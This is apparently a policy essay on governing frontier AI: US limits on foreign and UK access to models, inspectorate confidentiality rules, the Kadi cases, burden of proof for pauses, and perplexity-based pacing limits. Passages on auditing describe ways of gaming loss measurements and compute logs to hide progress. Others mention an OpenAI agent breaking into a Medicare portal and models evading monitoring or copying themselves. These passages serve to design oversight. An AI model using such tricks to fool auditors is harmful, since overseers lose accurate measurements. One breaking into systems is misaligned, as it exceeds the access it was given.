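The instruction itself is not public, and the later evidence is mixed. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. But NIST, the centre's parent body, lists several newer publications, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, joint work with UK AISI, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

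The centre therefore did not stop publishing altogether. Most of this evidence is consistent with a halt limited to its own reports on American models. Such a halt would leave a deciding body with American government findings about Chinese models but few about American ones. Chinese officials would have good reason to dismiss evidence that a government published only about its competitors.

### The bar on foreign nationals

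On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that the order included the company's own foreign employees. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The department later allowed an undisclosed set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls on 30 June.

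CEPA, a think tank, says the order was meant to stop attackers from using the models, but thinks it ended up hurting the people defending computer systems. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger objection is that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

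A lasting bar of this kind would keep a developer's best model from many of the people who built it. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that only 37% of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree there. A foreign degree does not make someone a foreign national, and some of these researchers have since become US citizens, but the figure shows how international the field is.

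The effect on an international inspectorate would be worse. The order excluded people by nationality, regardless of their security vetting, so it barred a British inspector with years of classified work while the department had no objection to an ordinary American customer. The inspectorate could send only its American staff to examine American models. If China adopted the same rule, only Chinese staff could examine Chinese models, and each country's citizens would be judging their own country's companies.

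A treaty could avoid this by requiring governments to license named inspectors, since export controls normally allow for licences. The June order restricted access to the models themselves, so foreign staff without a licence could not rerun a test, though they could perhaps still read a written summary of it.

### How Britain's testers lost and regained access

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and released it only to a set of American organisations. UK AISI did not receive it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

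On 24 September, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI released three other models, Politico reported that the White House had asked AISI to wait to test new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

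On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the news, but neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to requests for comment. The evidence for the reversal is therefore the *Telegraph*'s account alone.

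The two reports are 17 days apart, and the government published no rule either time. AISI could not have known in September how long the restriction would last, and it cannot know whether the restriction will return.

### The case for testing at home first

If a new model can break into government networks, officials need time to fix the weaknesses, and each extra tester adds some risk of a leak before they finish. Official testers may pose a higher risk than most, because bodies like AISI often receive versions with the safeguards reduced or switched off. A wait of up to 30 days is also minor compared with the harm a leaked attack tool could do.

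The added risk still has to be compared with the risk the government already accepts. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations that defend computer systems. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^150, or about 52.9%. One more organisation would raise it to about 53.1%. AISI's less restricted version might make its share of the risk several times larger, but that share would still be a small part of the total.

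Allies also run much of the same software, so while American officials repair their own systems, British hospitals and banks remain exposed to flaws that the British government does not know about. If a developer releases a model as soon as the American review ends, AISI cannot test it before the public can use it. A short delay with a fixed end date seems defensible, provided that the ally then gets time of its own before release. The September request, as reported, did not guarantee a short, fixed delay or time for the ally.

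Critics also object to the NSA's role. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The director must consult other officials, but none has a veto. One heads the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA is also a likely user of these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced ones widely available to their professionals.

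Civilian experts have some part in government testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that brings the NSA together with the departments of Commerce, Energy and others to test models for national security risks. But Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

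Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This arrangement would probably catch technical mistakes, though it would add some time. A foreign government would find it less reassuring, because the centres depend on the US Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

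### Ways to use evidence that most members cannot see

Suppose the NSA finds that an American model can attack power grids, and the US government tells a deciding body that development should pause. The body's other members could demand the full test record, but there are also arrangements under which they would see less.

| Method | Who sees the full record | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
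| Cleared panel | A few experts whom the government has vetted | Someone outside the agency checks the reasoning | The government can influence who sits on it |
| Summary without detail | Nobody new | Every member reads the same text | Readers cannot tell what is missing |
| Graded circulation | Some members | The members with full access can question the finding | Members decide on unequal evidence |
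| Reading on the host's premises | Named inspectors | No copies leave the country | The host can end access |

The IAEA used something close to a cleared panel when Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003–04 and handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. Letting ordinary staff study the designs would have shared knowledge the agency is meant to keep from spreading, so specialists from nuclear-armed countries examined them, and the documents went to the United States under the agency's seal. This worked because Libya was cooperating and the five recognised nuclear powers already knew how to build a warhead. No equivalent group of countries could safely read a list of unpatched software flaws, since each could use it against the others.

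The Security Council gave its members different levels of access in December 2002, after Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members received the whole text. The ten elected members received a much shorter version without the material that might help someone build a weapon. Syria, one of the ten, objected. The elected members, like the permanent five, had to judge whether Iraq was telling the truth, but they had to do so without the technical passages.

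A summary would be easier to trust if a cleared panel had compared it with the full record. It could leave out the prompts, flaws and targets, and still state:

- which version of the model the agency tested, and with which safeguards;
- how many times it ran each test, and how often the model succeeded;
- what result would have counted as safe;
- whether anyone on the panel disagreed, and about what.

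The agency could also file a hash of the full record on the day of the test, so that if the record were made public, anyone could check whether it had been changed since.

### The confidentiality rules of existing inspectorates

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a country keep its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises. Inspectors can read them there and return to them later, but can't take copies. The agency can publish a summary of what it learns only if its Board and the countries directly concerned agree, so a country under suspicion can block a full public account.

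The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex has more detailed rules. The OPCW sorts sensitive information into three grades, from "restricted" to "highly protected", and gives staff only what their work requires. It must tell a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read confidential information about that country. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If an employee leaks confidential information, the director-general can lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. A separate commission settles disputes between a member country and the OPCW about breaches.

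These rules also entitle every member to routinely receive other members' declarations and general reports on inspection results, which it must keep confidential. A deciding body could likewise let every member see a minimum of information in confidence, and set stricter grades of access for anything beyond that.

The penalties might work less well for AI. A chemical company that loses a secret process suffers commercial harm, and the convention says the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A leaked attack tool or set of model weights could do far more damage, and prosecuting the leaker would not get it back. An AI body would do better to avoid holding such material, and instead read it on the host's premises or run its tests in a sealed computer.

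### The Kadi cases

Courts have considered whether an international body can act on evidence that the affected person cannot see. In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaida. Member states had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so within days. Nobody showed him the evidence, and the UN had no court or independent official he could appeal to.

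Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze as it applied to him. It held that the EU's own measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Security Council decision, though it did not claim the power to review the UN listing. The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept the freeze. He sued again, won in 2010, and won the final appeal in 2013.

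The 2013 judgment set out what an authority has to do:

- It must tell the person its reasons and consider the reply.
- The reasons must be specific enough to answer. The judges rejected a claim that Kadi had owned Albanian firms that channelled money to extremists, because it did not name the firms.
- At least one reason that could justify the measure must have evidence behind it. The authority has to supply that evidence, and the person does not have to disprove the allegation.
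- For security reasons the authority may keep evidence from the person, but the court must be able to see it and can consider whether a summary would do instead. If the authority will not show the court, the judges decide on what they have.

The EU lost because it could produce no evidence for those allegations that were specific enough. It had relied on the UN committee's summary without having the material behind it. A deciding body that ordered a pause based on an American summary would have the same problem if a court asked for proof.

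American courts are more willing to accept secrecy. In 2012 a federal judge upheld a separate US freeze on Kadi's assets, and American sanctions law allows judges to read classified evidence that the listed person never sees. British courts compromise in some security cases by having a vetted lawyer, called a special advocate, read the secret material and argue for the excluded person. After reading it, the advocate mostly may not speak to that person. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found this procedure inadequate when the person knew only general allegations and the decision rested mainly on the secret material.

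While the litigation continued, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, puts the case to the listed person and sends a recommendation to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep the listing or a member refers the matter to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after such a review. Most completed reviews have ended in removal, which suggests that many listings were weak or out of date.

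The EU's judges still found in 2013 that the UN's procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson is not a court and cannot make a government hand over classified evidence. Some governments have agreed to show her or him such evidence, but others can refuse.

If the EU enforced an international pause through its own law, a developer could bring the same kind of case as Kadi did. It would have an advantage he lacked, because it has its own records and can run its own tests. But if the evidence was a score on a classified NSA benchmark, the developer might not know which tasks the model had performed, and could not show that the test was faulty. A reviewer modelled on the Ombudsperson could check the score on the developer's behalf, but only if the treaty obliged governments to show the reviewer the benchmark.

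## How should a body decide on a pause when evidence is withheld?

In Kadi's case, the EU's judges put the burden of proof on the authorities. A treaty on AI could do the same by requiring the deciding body to show that a model is dangerous before ordering a halt. Work would then continue when evidence is missing, and the public would bear the risk. The treaty could instead require the developer to show that the model is safe before continuing. Work would then stop when evidence is missing, which would harm the developer and deprive other people of the model's benefits.

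American law has put the burden of proof on companies in some cases and on the government in others. Since 1938, drug companies have had to show the government that a new drug is safe before selling it. For chemicals already on the market, a 1976 law required the Environmental Protection Agency to show an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years on its case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989, but an appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later.

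In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a short comment with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits, presumably because a developer with good enough safeguards could pass every threshold.

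Alaga and Schuett combine the two rules in their plan for coordinated pausing. A pause starts only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, so somebody must first find a danger. Developers may resume only when they meet predefined safety thresholds, which moves the burden of proof to them once the pause has begun. The plan depends on somebody running the test and reporting the result, so a developer that does neither won't trigger a pause.

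### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can hide facts but cannot lie about them ends up disclosing almost everything, even without a legal duty to do so. Grossman wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, and Milgrom about a salesman facing a sceptical buyer.

Suppose that each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, that the scores are evenly spread, and that anyone can check a score once the developer discloses it. If the deciding body assumes that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent developers now average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose. The body can then treat any silent developer as having a score of 0.

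This reasoning fails if disclosure harms the developer, because good developers can then stay silent as well as bad ones. Suppose each point in the body's estimate is worth one unit to the developer, and that a developer loses 10 units by disclosing because rivals learn something. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent. One with a score of exactly 20 would end up with 10 if it disclosed, the same as the average for the silent group. If the loss is 30 units, everyone below 60 stays silent, and at 50 units or more nobody discloses.

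It also fails if some developers don't know their own score. Suppose 25 out of 100 have no result, and the body cannot tell which. If tested, they would average 50. Of the other 75, the 25 with scores below about 33 can withhold them and be mistaken for developers with no result. The two groups together average 33, so a developer with a score of 33 gains nothing by disclosing. Even if only 4 in 100 lacked a result, developers with scores up to about 17 could do the same.

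Developers often lack the answer, as OpenAI did for weeks after its agent broke into the Medicare portal. A company can also avoid finding out by not running a test. The body could reduce this problem by requiring a particular test by a set date. A developer with no result would then have broken the rule and could not use ignorance as an excuse.

### Adverse inference in court

Courts have long treated a refusal to supply evidence as a reason to believe the evidence is unfavourable, a practice lawyers call adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. An honest goldsmith would have lost nothing by showing the stones, much as Grossman and Milgrom assume about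 disclosure.

The International Court of Justice was more cautious in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, so the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, and found Albania responsible. But Britain also refused to hand over some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to infer anything from that refusal that the events did not support.

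Both parts of that judgment are useful for AI. A developer has exclusive control over its logs, much as Albania had over its coast, so the body should be able to rely on indirect evidence such as chip counts and employees' reports. A refusal with a plausible security reason is much weaker evidence.

### How much a refusal reveals

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, so the prior chance that any one is dangerous is 20%. Developers withhold evidence for 80% of the dangerous models and, to protect their secrets, for 40% of the safe ones.

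| | Dangerous models with evidence withheld | Safe models with evidence withheld | Chance of danger after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidential channel | 160 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 160/480 = 33% |
| Trusted confidential channel | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 160/200 = 80% |

Without a trusted confidential channel for sharing evidence, 80% of developers of dangerous models refuse to share it, as do 40% of developers of safe models. A refusal then raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 33%, because two-thirds of refusals come from developers of safe models. With the channel, only 5% of developers of safe models refuse, so most refusals concern dangerous models. The higher the ratio between the two refusal rates, the more strongly a refusal indicates danger, and the channel raises that ratio from 2 (80/40) to 16 (80/5).

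This calculation assumes that developers trust the channel. If developers of safe models only partly trusted it and still refused 20% of the time, a refusal would imply a 50% chance that the model was unsafe. A body that leaked one company's secrets would therefore make every later refusal weaker evidence that a model is unsafe.

The chance that a model is dangerous after a refusal also depends on the starting estimate. If only 5% of models were dangerous, that chance would be about 10% without the channel and 46% with it. Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI developers. A body could roughly estimate how often developers withhold harmless evidence by first asking for records of older models that everyone agrees are safe.

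Sometimes the home government decides whether a developer can share its model. If it forbids sharing any new model with foreigners, developers of dangerous and safe models refuse at the same rate, so a refusal leaves the chance of danger at 20%. If it blocks only the models it considers most capable, a refusal is some evidence of capability, but weaker evidence about whether the developer has made the model safe.

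### How much proof is enough?

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. Courts rarely put numbers on their standards, but "more likely than not" means above 50%, and 95% is a reasonable figure for a very strict standard. The table applies both rules to the chances in the example.

| Rule and standard | 20% chance of danger | 33% | 80% |
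|---|---|---|---|
| Body must show danger is more likely than not | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| Body must be 95% sure of danger | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Developer must show safety is more likely than not | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| Developer must show 95% certainty of safety | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The burden of proof decides all of these cases at the stricter standard but none at the lower one, where it matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. A treaty that assigned the burden without setting the standard would therefore leave most of the argument unresolved.

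One way to choose the standard is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let H be the harm from letting a dangerous model continue, C the harm from halting a safe one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. A halt is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, so p must exceed C/(C + H). If H equals C, the threshold is 50%. If H is 4 times C, the threshold is 20%, and if H is 19 times C, it is 5%. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe will therefore want a halt on much weaker evidence than someone who expects repairable damage.

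If a safety rule is so strict that no developer can meet it, a developer with good evidence gets the same result as one with none, and neither has a reason to disclose anything. Requiring 95% certainty that a frontier model is safe would have this effect, because testers cannot yet show that, as Apollo Research's inconclusive three days with Astra suggest. The standard has to be achievable for a developer that takes safety seriously.

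### The proposal to limit text prediction

OpenAI's proposal needs a way to measure progress towards each threshold. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next token in a very large body of text. To measure its perplexity, testers give it new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

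loss = average of −ln(probability)
perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Lower perplexity and loss mean better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of 1.39. At 1/3, its perplexity would be 3 and its loss 1.10.

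Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that competitors would learn more about the company's position from them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February. The data covered 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on text from its own codebase.

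Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the less capable model first.
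- **Developers can game it.** A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing.
- **It could push companies towards riskier methods.** A company that could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce behaviour its makers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

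Other evidence supports the first objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that open-weight reasoning models with a fixed perplexity still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). On that estimate, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to closed models, especially once developers had reason to focus on other methods.

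Even so, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of limits. They thought people would probably notice blatant gaming and improve the standard over time. They were more worried that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then catch up quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it.

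OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures came 12 days apart and look a little like the process Grossman and Milgrom described. After OpenAI published, people could ask why its competitors had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thanked the company and noted that Anthropic had shared less. But Grossman and Milgrom's result requires claims that others can check. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, pointed out that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company measured its own models on its own data.

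### Who would take the measurement?

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite.

An auditor would spot that quickly, but a less extreme version could still hide a lot of progress. Suppose a token makes up 1% of the test text, and the company trains its model to give that token a probability of one in a million. This adds 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.14, to the average loss. If OpenAI's figures use the same scale, that would hide almost eleven months of progress at the recent rate.

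A limit would also give developers a reason to report a high loss, whereas they normally like to report a low one because it suggests a strong model. OpenAI's November figures came before any limit existed, so they are probably more reliable on this point than figures reported afterwards would be. A deciding body should collect a baseline before it announces where the limit will be.

Larsen and colleagues observed that Pachocki's article did not specify who would judge compliance. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They also want skilled auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. METR's team at Anthropic could try this now. If a developer would not let an international body's staff read the code, the body could use a sealed computer.

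The test text would have to be secret and new, or the developer could train on it or tailor its training to it. The auditors would also need to measure loss in a common unit, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 50 on a passage of 100 characters. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their average losses per token are 2.5 and 2, but both have a loss of 0.5 per character.

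Some disputes over whether a company gamed a measurement would have no clear answer. Larsen and colleagues ask how auditors should treat a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or that changes how it splits text into tokens. Either could be honest research. A body that treated every unusual method as an attempt to deceive would penalize companies for trying new ideas, so it would need to ask for an explanation and repeat the measurement in another way.

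Counting computing power instead would avoid this problem but would miss important models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网. Alongside loss, Kaplan would prefer to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's redacted report on Anthropic suggests that outsiders would find this speedup hard to check.

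Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest checking how companies divide their computing power. Each company would log all its work, and auditors would check the logs. In their example, research to improve capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. They say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. That error could hide a small breach but not the difference between 66% and 20%.

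If outsiders could take a measurement without exposing the model, a developer's refusal to let them would be fairly strong evidence that it is near or over the limit, whatever is being measured, because a developer well within the limit would lose little by agreeing. If a developer agrees and the result is strange, that is harder to interpret, and the body should not treat it as a refusal.

### Accusations, frequent reporters and legitimate secrets

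A company could use adverse inference against a competitor by accusing it of hiding a dangerous model, so that the competitor would have to open its files or risk a halt. Alaga and Schuett's plan reduces the temptation to do this, because other developers must also pause work on similar models. The deciding body could reduce it further by sending every developer the same questions on the same dates. An accusation could then affect which records inspectors check first, but a refusal would count against a company only if the body had asked its competitors too.

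A body that relied on reported incidents could also punish the wrong company. Suppose one developer has 20 serious incidents and finds and reports 16, while another has 40 and finds and reports 8. The first appears twice as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents. Inspectors could correct for this by staging harmless incidents and measuring what share each company detects. If the first detects 80% and the second 20%, dividing their reported incidents by those rates gives the actual totals of 20 and 40.

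OpenAI took a similar risk when it published its loss figures. According to the resulting analysis, OpenAI's progress had sped up sevenfold, while outsiders could not make the same calculation for Anthropic. A deciding body should be more lenient about a problem that a developer reports promptly than about one that inspectors or journalists discover, and limited relief from liability could help. But leniency should affect only the penalty, not the decision on a pause, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when the company reports it honestly.

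Legitimate secrecy is a harder objection, because a company can have good reasons to refuse even a well-designed request, such as one that would expose a list of unpatched software flaws. The body should therefore draw an adverse inference only after offering the developer a way to answer without revealing the secret, such as a sealed test or a summary that a cleared reader has checked. If the developer rejects every such offer without explaining why, secrecy becomes a less convincing reason for refusing.

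### Responses short of a full halt

The body does not have to choose between ignoring a refusal and stopping a company's work. It could respond in stages:

1. It sends a specific question with a deadline of a few days, and offers a confidential way to answer. Meanwhile, the developer must preserve its records and not expand its use of the model.
2. If the developer does not answer, the body demands an inspection, with managed access to protect unrelated secrets.
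3. If the developer refuses, or the inspection settles nothing, the body issues a finding of "unable to conclude". It states what it asked for, what it offered and what reason the developer gave.
4. The finding blocks the next step, such as a larger training run or wider use inside the company. A halt to existing work would need separate evidence of danger.

The body has reason to start with small measures, because they take less evidence to justify. If a week's freeze does a hundredth of the harm it could prevent, a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify it. The low threshold also makes freezes easy to abuse, so a freeze should end automatically unless the body produces stronger evidence to renew it.

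An inspection can be better than an immediate halt even when the evidence already favours a halt. Suppose the chance of danger is 33%, as it is after a refusal without a confidential channel, and a dangerous model would do 4 times as much harm as a needless halt. If the harm from a needless halt is 1, the expected harm is 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 from halting now and 0.33 × 4 = 1.33 from doing nothing. If an inspection would settle the question, the only harm from waiting for it is what might happen in the meantime. That expected harm is less than the expected harm from halting now unless at least half of the total harm could occur before the inspectors finish.

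This calculation favours inspections for slow dangers, such as a gradual loss of oversight over AI research, and an immediate freeze if a model could copy itself to other computers within hours. A developer could prolong the delay by answering part of each question just before the deadline, so the body should fix the total time in advance.

If a developer that has refused an open request also refuses a trusted confidential channel, the chance of danger in the example rises to between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if every developer that rejects the confidential channel would also have rejected the open request, and 89% if the two refusals are independent. Independence is unrealistic, because a secretive company is likely to refuse both. Either figure would justify a halt if the standard were "more likely than not", but not if the body had to be 95% sure.

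"Unable to conclude" is a weaker finding than "dangerous", and a treaty would have to state what follows from it. If the treaty required a pause only when inspectors found danger, a developer could keep working by withholding evidence. A treaty that required a pause unless inspectors found the work safe would stop everything, even if they had only run out of time. Blocking only the next step is a reasonable compromise, because the developer keeps what it has but cannot build something more powerful until it answers the inspectors.

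The IAEA's Board reported North Korea's refusal of a special inspection to the Security Council without knowing what the closed sites contained. A deciding body could likewise report a refusal without having seen the evidence when a home government forbids a developer to answer. The finding should name the government, because the company could not have complied, and the body should negotiate access with that government before blaming the developer.
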